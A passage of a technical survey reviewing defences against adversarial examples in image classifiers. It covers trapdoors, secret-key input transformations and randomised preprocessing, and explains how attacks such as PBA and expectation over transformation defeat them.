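The first term is the system's recorded answer, so the attacker needs no gradient through the secret trigger. Each answer contains ten scores, so about 78 images are enough to determine the 784 unknown values. The attacker can reuse the answers from the mask search. Each of the three steps recovered its secret perfectly in a separate test on 100 newly trained networks.

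An attacker who knows the secrets can treat the defended system as an ordinary white-box target. On the defenders' own MNIST models, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the attack produced the chosen wrong class for 92% of images. Carlini describes this as cutting robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%. But the 8% counts every image that missed the chosen class, even if the system put it in another wrong class, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

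GPT-4, OpenAI's main language model at the time, wrote all the attack code from Carlini's instructions. Carlini supplied the ideas, including some bad ones, such as trying to recover the pattern before the permutation. Carlini thought writing the code by hand would have been faster.

The original evaluation contained warning signs. It reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even when they could change each pixel by twice the full brightness range. With that budget an attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else, so the attacks must have been faulty. Zhu and colleagues also did not try to extract the secret on which the whole defence depended by querying the system. That violates Carlini and colleagues' requirement that a secret be non-extractable. The secret wasn't easy to replace either, because the paper never defined the set of possible triggers and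 only suggested trying different patterns.

### How the traps reveal themselves

Both backdoor-based defences had passed some tests of secrecy using *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 method that searches a trained network for hidden triggers and tries to reconstruct them. Shan and colleagues found that it failed to detect the trapdoors when every class had one, and Zhu and colleagues found that the pattern it reconstructed from AI-Guardian didn't match the real trigger. But *Neural Cleanse* is meant to find malicious backdoors in a few classes, so it looks for classes that differ from the rest. Shan and colleagues note that it stops working when more than 36% of classes have a backdoor.

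An attacker on a trapdoored network doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger, because ordinary adversarial perturbations already reveal the signature. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) point out in *DISTIL* that existing reconstruction methods can't guarantee that they have found a real trigger instead of an ordinary perturbation. This is a serious flaw for someone inspecting a network for backdoors, but it hardly matters to an attacker trying to evade a trapdoor detector. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found the same resemblance in backdoored networks, whose adversarial images had features similar to those of triggered ones, and used it to erase backdoors.

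A network trained only on a trapdoored model's answers can inherit the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues trained a substitute network by querying a trapdoored one, then attacked the substitute. Their detector caught more than 95% of the resulting images, because the substitute had inherited the trapdoor. They count this as a success for the defence, which it is against an attacker who doesn't know about trapdoors. But it also means that an attacker can obtain a copy of the trapdoor to study without seeing the weights.

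A trapdoor that catches more attacks is also easier to expose. To catch nearly every attack, it must draw nearly all of them towards the same signature. The more consistently it does so, the fewer perturbed images an attacker has to average to estimate that signature.

Attractors avoid this problem because they lead different images in different directions, so there is no single signature to average. Zhang and colleagues give this as an advantage over trapdoors, and it may well make the messages harder to recover. But the attackers who smoothed the gradient or used a surrogate didn't need to recover the messages.

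## Transforming inputs under a secret key

These defences use a secret key to scramble every training image and every image submitted for classification. A network trained only on scrambled images works only on images scrambled in the same way. Someone who steals the network without the key therefore can't run it correctly, and so can't compute the gradient of the system the defender uses.

### Shuffling the whole image

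Taran and colleagues placed a keyed transformation in front of an ordinary classifier to give the defender an "information advantage" (Li later called this a "knowledge gap") that most defences of the time lacked. They also required the transformation to be independent of the training data, so that an attacker with the same data couldn't learn it. In their experiments, the key picks a random permutation of an image's 784 pixels.

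On MNIST, this cut the error rate under three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack from about 100% to between 8.6% and 14.5%, and under FGSM from 92.1% to 18.0%. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 2 percentage points. On Fashion-MNIST, FGSM still raised the error rate from 11.2% to 27.5%. Taran and colleagues didn't test PGD. They also seem to have computed the perturbations on the ordinary classifier, so their results, like Li's, combine the effects of the secret and the private weights.

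On the 784-pixel linear classifier, this key would hide nothing. If $P$ is the permutation, training on shuffled images simply produces shuffled weights $Pw$, and

$$(Pw)\cdot(Px) + b = w \cdot x + b.$$

If a model ignores which pixels are neighbours, its score and gradient are the same for every key used to shuffle the pixels, so an attacker unaware of the key can train on plain images and get the right gradient. A convolutional network's filters look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, which the shuffle scatters. The keyed network therefore has to learn different features, and these are worse. When AprilPyone and Kiya tried whole-image shuffling on colour photographs, clean accuracy was 65.16% on CIFAR-10 and 9.99% on ImageNet.

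Taran's group later ran several keyed channels in parallel and added their scores. According to *Robustification of deep net classifiers by key based diversified aggregation with pre-filtering* (2019), this combination withstood grey-box and black-box attacks and was more accurate than the ordinary classifier.

### Scrambling small blocks

AprilPyone and Kiya solved the accuracy problem by scrambling pixels only within small blocks and keeping the blocks in place. They adapted the idea from methods for encrypting photographs on social networks. Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022) explain in *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* that such methods hide what a picture shows but still let programs compress it or learn from it.

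The defender splits each image into blocks of $M \times M$ pixels. With $M = 4$ and three colour channels, a block holds 48 values. The defender uses the key to generate one pattern for these 48 positions, applies it to every block and puts the blocks back in place. The network is trained on the transformed images. At test time, the defender transforms each new image in the same way with the same key.

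There are three versions. The table shows what each might do to a tiny greyscale block with the values 10, 200, 60 and 120.

| Version | What happens to the block | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling | The values move to places 3, 1, 4 and 2 | 200, 120, 10, 60 |
| Bit flipping | The second and third values become 255 minus themselves | 10, 55, 195, 120 |
| FFX encryption | A cipher replaces the second and third values with numbers from 0 to 999 | 10, 731, 18, 120 |

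(The two encrypted numbers are invented. In the real method, a password determines them, and the defender then rescales the whole image.)

Suppose an attacker brightens the second pixel from 200 to 203. After shuffling, the block contains 203 instead of 200, and after flipping it contains 52 instead of 55. Either way, the perturbation reaches the network at full size. Only FFX disrupts it, since 203 might become any number, and even FFX leaves half the positions unchanged. A strong cipher applied to the whole image would destroy every perturbation, but it would also destroy the picture, leaving the network nothing to learn from.

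The network also needs the same key for every image. Kiya and colleagues recommend a different key for each picture when the aim is privacy, because this protects against someone who has seen a picture both before and after encryption. The classifier lacks that protection. With pixel shuffling, an attacker who had one image and its scrambled version could work out the entire pattern if one of the original's blocks contained 48 different values. *Beyond Classification* (2026), a study of learning from scrambled images, adds that under a fixed key a network may use regularities that the key creates. The trained weights could then reveal something about the key.

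### Guessing the key

AprilPyone and Kiya assume that the attacker has stolen the weights but must run the network with a guessed key. On CIFAR-10, an undefended network had 95.45% clean accuracy, and PGD fooled it on every image. PGD took 50 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the results for the defended networks with blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. Every row after the first shows the percentage of images on which the attack succeeded.

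| | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 91.8 | 93.4 | 92.3 |
| PGD with a guessed key | 3.3 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| PGD with the key from a random search | 4.5 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| PGD with a key improved by swaps | 3.7 | 77.8 | 3.3 |
| EOT over 30 guessed keys | 1.7 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Surrogate trained under another key | 5.1 | 1.5 | 6.4 |

With FFX, the network had 91.48% accuracy under PGD, compared with 46.44% for a fast form of adversarial training. On ImageNet, the three versions lowered clean accuracy from 73.7% to about 72.4%, and PGD succeeded on 3.8% to 6.6% of images.

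The swapping attack starts from a random pattern, swaps two entries, and keeps the swap if the network becomes more accurate on a batch of 128 images. Bit flipping has about $3 \times 10^{13}$ possible patterns, but the attacker doesn't have to try them all, because a partly correct pattern already gives better accuracy than a wrong one. Pixel shuffling has $48!$, or about $10^{61}$, and the attack failed against it. The attack also failed against FFX, possibly because the attacker used the wrong password. AprilPyone and Kiya let the attacker assume any password, on the grounds that it doesn't matter, but a different password gives different encrypted numbers even when the attacker has found the right positions.

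Bit flipping became a weaker defence with larger blocks, even though they allow more keys and so should make guessing harder. With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, the key is about 763 bits, compared with 45 bits for the smaller blocks, but PGD with a guessed key succeeded on 98.98% of images.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) failed because it averages gradients over keys that the defender doesn't use. The stolen weights work with only one key. With the 30 wrong keys, the network's predictions are close to random, so the average gradient is a poor estimate of the real system's gradient.

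The use of a guessed key is a more serious flaw in the black-box tests. AprilPyone and Kiya ran three attacks that need only the model's outputs. One of them, SPSA, fooled the undefended network on every image, but it fooled the network defended by pixel shuffling on only 3.0% of images. A real service applies the correct key to every image a user sends, so these tests show little about how well it would resist such attacks.

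### Training a way around the key

Taran and colleagues had concluded that an attacker could not train a "bypass" around the key, because the attacker never sees a transformed image. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, by Rusu, Calian and colleagues at DeepMind, showed that an attacker can train one without transformed images by using the stolen network. The network classifies well only when its inputs have the right form, so the attacker can use its accuracy to guide the training.

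Their attack, parametric bypass approximation (PBA), freezes the stolen weights $\theta$ and trains a small replacement $h_\psi$ for the secret transformation:

$$\min_\psi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[L\big(f_\theta(h_\psi(x)), y\big)\right].$$

The training data are ordinary images $x$ with their correct labels $y$. Once the replacement works, the attacker runs PGD on $f_\theta(h_\psi(x))$, where every part is known and has a derivative.

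Against pixel shuffling, the replacement is a single linear layer that mixes the 48 values in a block. Every possible shuffle can be written as such a layer, with one weight of 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere. PBA turns a search through $10^{61}$ patterns into gradient descent on $48 \times 48 = 2{,}304$ weights, which can adjust all of them slightly at each step. The swapping attack had to find improvements one swap at a time and could get stuck when no single swap helped.

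Rusu and colleagues trained their own pixel-shuffling network, which reached 97.0% clean accuracy. PBA reduced its robust accuracy to 0% at the same budget of 8/255, without the key or any queries.

Attacks worked well even without access to the weights. Perturbations made on an ordinary network left the shuffling network with 60.7% accuracy, where an image counted as correct only if it survived all the attacks. Perturbations made on two publicly available, adversarially trained networks left it with 30.6% and 21.2%. None of these surrogates was trained on scrambled images. AprilPyone and Kiya's surrogate was trained on images scrambled under a guessed key, and its perturbations fooled their network on only about 5% of images, so imitating the defence seems to have made the surrogate less useful for attacks.

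The same thing happened with LINAC, a keyed defence that Rusu and colleagues proposed themselves. For each image, LINAC trains a tiny network to reproduce the colour at every pixel position, starting from a secret 64-bit seed. It then passes the network's internal activations, 256 numbers per pixel, to the classifier. Accuracy on clean images was 93.1%. With 100,000 guessed seeds, it averaged about 30% and never exceeded 57%, so guessing didn't give the attacker a usable copy. Attacks using ten surrogates with other seeds left accuracy above 75%, but an attack using one adversarially trained surrogate reduced it to 39.2%, and PBA reduced it to 35.3%. Rusu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that LINAC is robust. It also roughly doubles the computation needed for each prediction.

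### The replies

*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, by the designers of the block-wise method, accepts this finding and adds a result on ImageNet. Under AutoAttack, the earlier method's accuracy was 66.95% in one scenario but 10.06% when the attacker used a guessed key.

Their new defence starts from a public network that cuts an image into patches. It retrains only the first layer, which turns each patch into a list of numbers, and the last, which picks the class. The defender does this separately for each of five keys, and each prediction uses one key at random. Clean accuracy fell from 80.2% to 71.6%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 64.7% when the perturbations came from the public network and 70.1% when they came from surrogates with guessed keys. An EOT attacker who prepared five keyed copies succeeded on 14.8% of images, up from 8.5% with one copy.

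These figures look much better than 10.06%, but AprilPyone and Kiya's original attacker had all the weights, while this one lacks those of the retrained layers, which PBA needs. The defence therefore avoids PBA by keeping more of the model private, and nothing suggests that the keys themselves have become harder to bypass. The reported attacks did not include adversarially trained surrogates, which had worked well for Rusu and colleagues.

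Another defence addresses attacks that query the model. In *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) state that a keyed model remains open to black-box attacks, which don't need the key. They trained four vision transformers on CIFAR-10, each with its own pixel-shuffling key, and compared a simple ensemble, which averages the outputs of all four models, with a random ensemble, which averages the outputs of at least three, chosen at random for each prediction.

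| Model | Clean accuracy | Under the best gradient attack | Under the Square query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undefended network | 99.03 | 0.0 | 0.85 |
| Simple ensemble | 98.27 | 98.18 | 1.54 |
| Random ensemble | 98.20 | 98.22 | 76.50 |

Against an attacker who can query the real system, four secret keys raised accuracy from 0.85% to 1.54%. The fixed keys stopped gradient attacks almost completely but gave almost no other protection. This contrast is typical of gradient masking, and so is the random ensemble's slightly higher accuracy under gradient attack than on clean inputs.

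Nearly all the protection against query-based attacks came from the random choice of networks, but choosing at least three of the four allows only five combinations. An attacker could send each query several times and average the answers. AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised defences, which the same group had used on the patch embeddings, but Iijima and colleagues report only the standard attacks. The random ensemble's 76.29% accuracy under all of those attacks together is higher than the best adversarially trained network's score on RobustBench, but the two figures measure different things.

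No independent evaluation of these replies or of the block-wise method appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) proposes another keyed defence, a detector with a fixed secret string of bits, and considers an attacker who knows everything except the string and treats it as a random draw. EOT over guessed keys also treats the secret as random. Pixel shuffling had withstood this attack before PBA reduced its accuracy to zero.

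### What a new key costs

*Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) compares the training time for two ways of replacing a key. Retraining every weight of a public vision transformer under a new key took about 900 minutes on four A100 processors, or 60 processor-hours. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, took 1,200 minutes on one processor, a third of the computation.

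The table shows accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, with a budget of 4/255, when the attacker trained a surrogate under a guessed key.

| Block size | Clean, full retraining | Attacked, full retraining | Clean, LoRA | Attacked, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.4 | 81.5 | 81.1 | 51.6 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 82.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 0.7 |

Networks adapted to their keys with LoRA had almost no protection when the blocks were larger. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA's version of the first layer doesn't fully capture the scrambling. If so, the networks may rely on features that shuffling can't change, such as a block's average brightness, which would make them similar whatever their keys. Sharing most of their weights doesn't by itself explain the weak protection, because they share those weights with the public network too, and they kept more than 78% accuracy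 against perturbations made with that network.

Full retraining protected much better, though again only against ordinary surrogates. Changing the key also doesn't stop attacks that never used it, so a perturbation from an adversarially trained surrogate should work about as well on the new network as on the old one. After a change of key, an attacker who relies on queries has to query again, and one who relies on PBA has to steal the new weights and train a new bypass.

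### A different key for every copy

MaungMaung and colleagues envision phones and cars that each carry their own key so that an attack on one doesn't work on the rest.

*Sitatapatra*, by Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, had pursued this aim in 2019 by applying keys inside the network instead of to the image. After each convolutional layer, the system computes a polynomial of every activation, and training penalises results above a threshold. The polynomial's coefficients and the threshold are the key. After training, a detector flags any image that produces results above the threshold. The key also sets random scaling factors for the layer's channels, which are meant to make the gradients differ between copies of the network.

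One of the keys requires $2a^2 + 3a + 5 < 6$. Activations in these layers are never negative, so $a$ must stay below about 0.28. Another key, $0.1a^2 - a + 2 < 3$, allows values up to about 10.9, and these two copies differ a lot. A third key, $2a^2 + 4a + 5 < 6$, sets a limit of about 0.22, close to the first, and perturbations from that copy worked almost as well on the first copy as on their own. Many keys are therefore nearly identical, even though the coefficients can take endless values.

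Shumailov and colleagues tested whether attacks on one copy of a network transferred to another copy with a very different key. On MNIST, PGD perturbations that always fooled the first copy left the second with 98.4% accuracy. Protection was much weaker on CIFAR-10. For a small network, PGD perturbations of about 5/255 cut the second copy's accuracy from 90.1% to 41.9%, and the detector flagged only 1.8% of them. For the larger ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 60.9%, and the detector flagged 0.3%. The paper reports detecting over 95% of perturbed images on ResNet-18, but its figures show this only for Carlini-Wagner attacks that changed some pixels by at least a quarter of the brightness range.

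The keys helped somewhat. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.02, the small network kept 38.6% accuracy with different keys, compared with 24.2% for two ordinary networks that differed only in their random initialisation. For ResNet-18, the figures were 59.4% and 50.2%. The extra computation was between 0.6% and 7.5%.

Separate keys can also be used to trace an attack. Shumailov and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of four keyed copies an attacker had used to compute a perturbation. It was right for 72% of FGSM images and 40% of images from a mix of three attacks, compared with 25% for guessing. A manufacturer could use such a classifier to identify a compromised device if there were few enough keys to tell apart.

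Each key needs its own training run, so cost limits the number of keys. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a separate key for the cameras sold to each bank, and perhaps several dozen keys for a mass-market product, because a key for every cheap unit would be impractical. Someone who buys one of those cheap cameras can experiment on it freely, and any attack that works on it will also work on every other camera with the same key.

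## Random transformations and attacks on their average

A secret key protects a network only until the key leaks or an attacker uses training to get around it. Some defences need no lasting secret because they draw fresh randomness for each prediction. The attacker may know everything except the next draw, which the defender doesn't know in advance either.

### What the defences randomise

In 2017, Xie and colleagues proposed random resizing and padding. The defence rescales a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size and places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame of zeros. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position.

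Stochastic activation pruning randomises the network instead of the image. At each layer it sets some activations to zero, with a probability that depends on their size, and scales up the rest to compensate. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) describes other defences that add random noise to the input or draw the network's weights at random.

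The most elaborate of these defences is the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which combines many individually weak defences. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues introduced it in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2019). According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), its transformations include JPEG compression, swirling, noise, zooming and colour changes. For each prediction, BaRT picks several transformations and applies them in random order with random settings. Raff and colleagues reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work under attack. A summary by the chipmaker NVIDIA gives BaRT's top-5 accuracy under attack (how often the right class is among the network's five best guesses) as 57.1%.

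The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) attributes BaRT's strength partly to the number of possible sequences, $n!/(n-k)!$ for $k$ transformations out of $n$. Choosing 5 out of 25 gives up to 6.4 million, before counting the random settings. As with secret keys, though, the number of possibilities matters little. The attacker needs only the average gradient, and the precision of an average depends on how many samples they take and how much the samples vary. (For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 people is about as precise in a country of 300 million as in one of 3 million.)

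### From one gradient to the average

If the system applies a random transformation $t$, the loss $L(\theta, t(x), y)$ has a different gradient for each draw. A perturbation that raises the loss for one draw may depend on details that won't recur, such as the image's exact position in the frame. The attacker therefore does better to raise the average loss over all the draws the system might make:

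$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L(\theta, t(x+\delta), y)\right].$$

This is expectation over transformation (EOT), the method behind the 3D-printed turtle. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by drawing $K$ transformations, computing a gradient through each and taking the mean. Inside PGD, each step becomes

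$$x^{i+1} = \Pi\left(x^i + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(\theta, t_j(x^i), y)\right)\right).$$

The required $K$ depends on the noise. Suppose a pixel's gradient is normally distributed across draws, with a mean 0.2 times its standard deviation. A single sample then has the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging $K$ samples leaves the mean unchanged and divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{K}$, so the average has the right sign with probability $\Phi(0.2\sqrt{K})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

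The table applies this to a randomised defence whose average score equals that of the 784-pixel classifier. The clean image scores +1, and the attacker changes each pixel by 0.1 in a single step.

| Samples | Correct signs | Average score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | +0.38 |
| 3 | 64% | −0.06 |
| 10 | 74% | −0.85 |
| 100 | 98% | −2.74 |

Three samples are enough to change the average answer, but one is not. An attacker who knew the exact average gradient would reach −2.92, so 100 samples are nearly as effective.

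*Stochastic Security* (2020) reports that evaluations typically use 10 to 30 samples. With this much noise, that many samples would get 74% to 86% of the signs right. The paper argues that evaluators should judge a random defence by its average output, and take enough samples to estimate that average well before they call an attack successful. Otherwise they may count a single lucky draw as a success.

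An attacker may need to succeed on only one random draw. If the system classifies each image from a single draw and lets people resubmit, a perturbed image that fools it 20% of the time has an 89% chance of fooling it at least once in ten tries.

### The early defences under EOT

Xie and colleagues had attacked resizing and padding using a small set of fixed patterns, which left Inception-v3 with 32.8% accuracy on images it originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on more patterns as "computationally impossible". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* explains that these perturbations had overfitted to the fixed patterns. EOT, which draws new patterns at every step, reduced accuracy to 0% with perturbations limited to 0.031, about 8/255. It also produced the attacker's chosen class for every image, even though an attack counted as successful only if the system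 was wrong in all ten trials.

The original evaluation of activation pruning used only a single gradient step. With ten samples per step, and a fix for a numerical fault that made the gradients explode, the EOT attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that attackers usually didn't need EOT to defeat random defences, although the earlier results had seemed to show that they did. They re-ran the attacks on five published defences with only one sample per step, adjusting the number of steps and the step size. Against resizing and padding, the EOT attack had used 1,000 steps with 30 samples each, or 30,000 gradients per image. Plain PGD succeeded on every image with 200 gradients. Against activation pruning, it needed 500 gradients instead of 5,000.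 The lowest success rate across the five defences was 96.1%.

Plain PGD works because it makes a new random draw at every step, so many small steps also average the noise. If an attacker on the 784-pixel classifier takes 1,000 steps of 0.001 with one sample each, each pixel moves the right way 58% of the time. It therefore drifts towards the correct limit and reaches it after about 630 steps. After that, the noise pushes it back only slightly, and the average score ends near −2.8. If the attacker instead uses the 1,000 gradients for 100 steps of 0.01 with ten samples each, the score ends near −2.7, because a larger step moves a pixel further from the limit each time the sign is wrong.

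EOT became worthwhile when the defence was much noisier. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half the brightness range and allowed each attack 1,000 gradient calculations per image. PGD produced the chosen wrong class for 40.3% of images with ten samples per step, compared with 34.8% with one sample per step.

A small difference between PGD and EOT results therefore doesn't show that a defence is robust. *Beyond False Stability* (2026), which studies defences for models that connect images and text, reports only modest drops in accuracy when other attacks, including EOT, replace plain PGD. Plain PGD may already have averaged out most of the randomness in such a test.

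### BaRT and the quality of the gradient

Raff and colleagues did use EOT against BaRT, with up to 40 samples, but the gradient they computed for each sample was a problem. Some of BaRT's transformations have no useful derivative, so Raff and colleagues trained small networks to approximate those transformations and used the networks' derivatives instead, which is a form of BPDA.

Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and compared several ways of computing the gradient. They attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 16/255. The defence kept 52.3% accuracy when the gradient came from networks trained to imitate the transformations. Accuracy was lower, at 36.5%, even when the attack treated the transformations as doing nothing, and it fell to 25.2% when the attack used the exact gradient wherever one existed.

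One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network could depend only on input pixels up to ten places away, so the network couldn't imitate cropping, which can move parts of a 224-pixel image much further. Taking more samples wouldn't have solved this, because averaging reduces variance but doesn't remove a consistent bias, as *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) points out for a different kind of defence.

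Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the strongest random defence they could. They kept only transformations with exact gradients and used an automated search to tune how often and how strongly to apply each one. The table shows the defence's percentage accuracy under several attacks.

| Attack | Imagenette, ε = 16/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 81.1 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5 | 61.1 |
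| Plain EOT | 70.8 | 33.8 |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 6.3 | 29.9 |

The Imagenette defence looks excellent when judged by plain EOT. The stronger attack has much the same objective, but it gets a less noisy gradient from the same number of samples and uses that gradient more effectively.

Part of the improvement comes from the loss. Plain EOT computes the cross-entropy for each draw and averages the results. When the network is confident in the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy almost vanishes, so a few unusual draws can dominate the average. Sitawarin and colleagues average the logits first, to get $\bar{Z}$, and then maximise

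$$\max_{i \neq y} \bar{Z}_i - \bar{Z}_y,$$

the gap between the best wrong class and the correct one. They also give more weight to gradients that flow through the network's shortcut connections, which tend to agree better between draws. Finally, the attack combines several momentum terms that fade at different rates. Without momentum, the attack left 51% accuracy. With this momentum method but neither of the other changes, it left 23%. The full attack needed more than 1,000 steps before its results levelled off.

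AutoAttack did worst because it usually stops attacking an image as soon as the model misclassifies it. Against a random defence, that error may come from one random draw, and the model may classify the same image correctly on the next. The same problem may have inflated the 76% accuracy of Iijima and colleagues' random ensemble.

The randomised network kept 29.9% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, where an undefended network kept none, but the transformations lowered its clean accuracy from 95.1% to 81.1%. In the same comparison, the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues gave much more protection for a similar loss of clean accuracy, with 81.9% on clean images and 45.3% under attack.

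Combining the random defence with adversarial training didn't do better. It raised the defence's accuracy under attack to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 but only 8.7% on Imagenette. Sitawarin and colleagues could run only 50 attack steps during training, which were too few to find strong perturbations.

### Tolerating the randomness removes the protection

Random transformations make an ordinary network less accurate, so designers usually train it on transformed images until it handles them well. Gao and colleagues argue that this training undoes the defence. If a network $F$ gives the same answer for every random transformation $t$, so that $F(t(x)) = F(x)$, the attacker can ignore $t$ and attack $F$ directly.

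They illustrate this with a classifier whose input $x$ is a single number. There are two equally common classes, $y = -1$ and $y = +1$, and the inputs of each follow a normal distribution with mean $y$ and standard deviation 1. The best classifier takes the sign of $x$. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 to $x$. Training then moves the decision boundary by 1 to match, and a vote over many draws removes the remaining randomness.

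Setting the standard deviation of the random number to 1 and the attacker's budget to 0.5 gives these percentages:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |
| With the random shift | 71.1 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
| After training | 76.0 | 63.8 | 83.9 |
| After training, with a vote | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |

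Gao and colleagues measure robustness only on inputs that the classifier got right before the attack (the last column). By that measure, the random shift helps at first, and training and voting then remove the benefit. But robust accuracy over all inputs is never higher than without the defence. The shift moves one class away from the boundary and pushes half of the other class across it, so the classifier gives fewer correct answers, though the remaining ones are harder to change.

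Experiments on images showed the same trade-off. Gao and colleagues applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to Imagenette images and attacked the defence with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Training on transformed images raised accuracy on unattacked images above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. When the defence was Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 or more, this training made it much easier to force a particular wrong class, which had been almost impossible before.

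Their proof covers only a simple setting like the one-number example, so it doesn't rule out every use of randomness. In their 2022 blog post *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, they report finding no evidence that random preprocessing works against a white-box attacker. They suggest choosing at random between independent ways of solving the problem, so that an attacker has to defeat each one separately.

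### DRIFT and gradients that disagree

EOT works best when the gradients from different draws are partly aligned. DRIFT (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025), a defence for ImageNet classifiers, is designed to reduce this alignment. It places four small filters in front of an existing network and picks one at random for each prediction. Each filter adds a learned correction to the image. Training keeps the network accurate with every filter, penalises the squared cosine between the filters' gradients, and makes the filters resist perturbations computed on the unfiltered network.

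The next table shows the percentage accuracy that Guesmi and Shafique report on four networks, with a budget of 4/255 and 40 attack steps.

| Defence and attack | ResNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | DeiT-S | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaRT, PGD with BPDA and EOT | 6.0 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| DRIFT, PGD with BPDA and EOT | 60.2 | 53.7 | 57.2 | 64.2 |
| DRIFT, PGD with EOT | 53.8 | 50.4 | 48.2 | 56.7 |
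| DRIFT, AutoAttack with EOT | 50.1 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 54.9 |

DRIFT's filters have exact derivatives, so BPDA only replaces a correct gradient with a cruder one. The attack was stronger without BPDA on every network. DRIFT's lowest reported accuracy under attack on ResNet-v2 is 50.1%, below the 60.2% often quoted in comparison with BaRT's 6.0%.

The attack also used only five EOT samples per step, and five random draws from four filters miss at least one filter 77% of the time. With four gradients, one through each filter, an attacker could compute the exact average. Guesmi and Shafique don't report this attack, but they did try more samples on ViT-B/16. Accuracy fell from 57.6% with five samples to 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with twenty. At a budget of 8/255, it fell from 37.5% to 18.5%. Since accuracy was still falling at twenty samples, the exact average would probably lower it further.

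Even complete disagreement between the gradients would leave the attacker a useful direction. Suppose training succeeds perfectly, so that the $n$ gradients are equally long and all perpendicular to one another. The cosine between any one of them and their sum is then

$$\frac{g_i \cdot \sum_j g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\big\|\sum_j g_j\big\|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With four filters this cosine is 0.5, so by the formula of Demontis and colleagues a small step along the sum has half the full effect on every filter at once. An attack on the 784-pixel classifier needed a cosine of only 0.255. A defence would need 16 filters to get below that, but Guesmi and Shafique recommend three to five.

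Their theorem doesn't cover this attack, because it applies only to perturbations computed on a single filter. It also bounds the effect on other filters by the squared cosine, but the loss rises in proportion to the cosine itself, so a cosine of 0.5 preserves half the effect rather than a quarter.

PGD with EOT left ResNet-v2 with 53.8% accuracy when DRIFT's filters were trained with the two penalties on similar gradients, and 3.7% when they were trained without them. It is still unclear whether the penalties removed adversarial perturbations or only made them harder to find. Plain EOT also left Sitawarin and colleagues' Imagenette defence with 70.8% accuracy, but a better attack later reduced this to 6.3%. An informative test of DRIFT would use all four filters at every step, average the logits, add momentum and run for more than 1,000 steps. No independent attack on DRIFT appears to have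 been published.

### SAFER under its designers' own attack

Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, tested their random defence, SAFER, with and without EOT. SAFER is designed for networks that keep adapting to the unlabelled images they receive in use. It makes four randomly altered copies of each image and compares the network's internal features for all five versions. It then discards the version that agrees least with the others and averages the remaining predictions, giving more weight to those that agree.

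The main tests of SAFER used PGD perturbations from a surrogate model, with a budget of 8/255. On a set of art paintings, the attack reduced a standard self-adjusting network to 5.0% accuracy, while SAFER's accuracy was 71.7%. However, much of this protection needs no randomness. Across four kinds of picture, plain JPEG compression raised average accuracy under attack from 27.8% to 75.8%, and SAFER raised it to 79.8%.

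Koziak and Guo then let the attacker compute gradients through SAFER's random alterations. Accuracy on the paintings fell to 13–18% with one sample per step, 6–9% with four and 6–7% with eight. The undefended network's accuracy was 1–2%, so increasing the number of samples from one to eight cut SAFER's advantage from more than 10 percentage points to about 5.

The rule for combining the predictions made little difference, since a plain average did about as well under this attack. Koziak and Guo conclude that the random alterations themselves are the weakness, and they claim robustness only against perturbations transferred from a surrogate model.

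## Masked gradients and how attackers replace them

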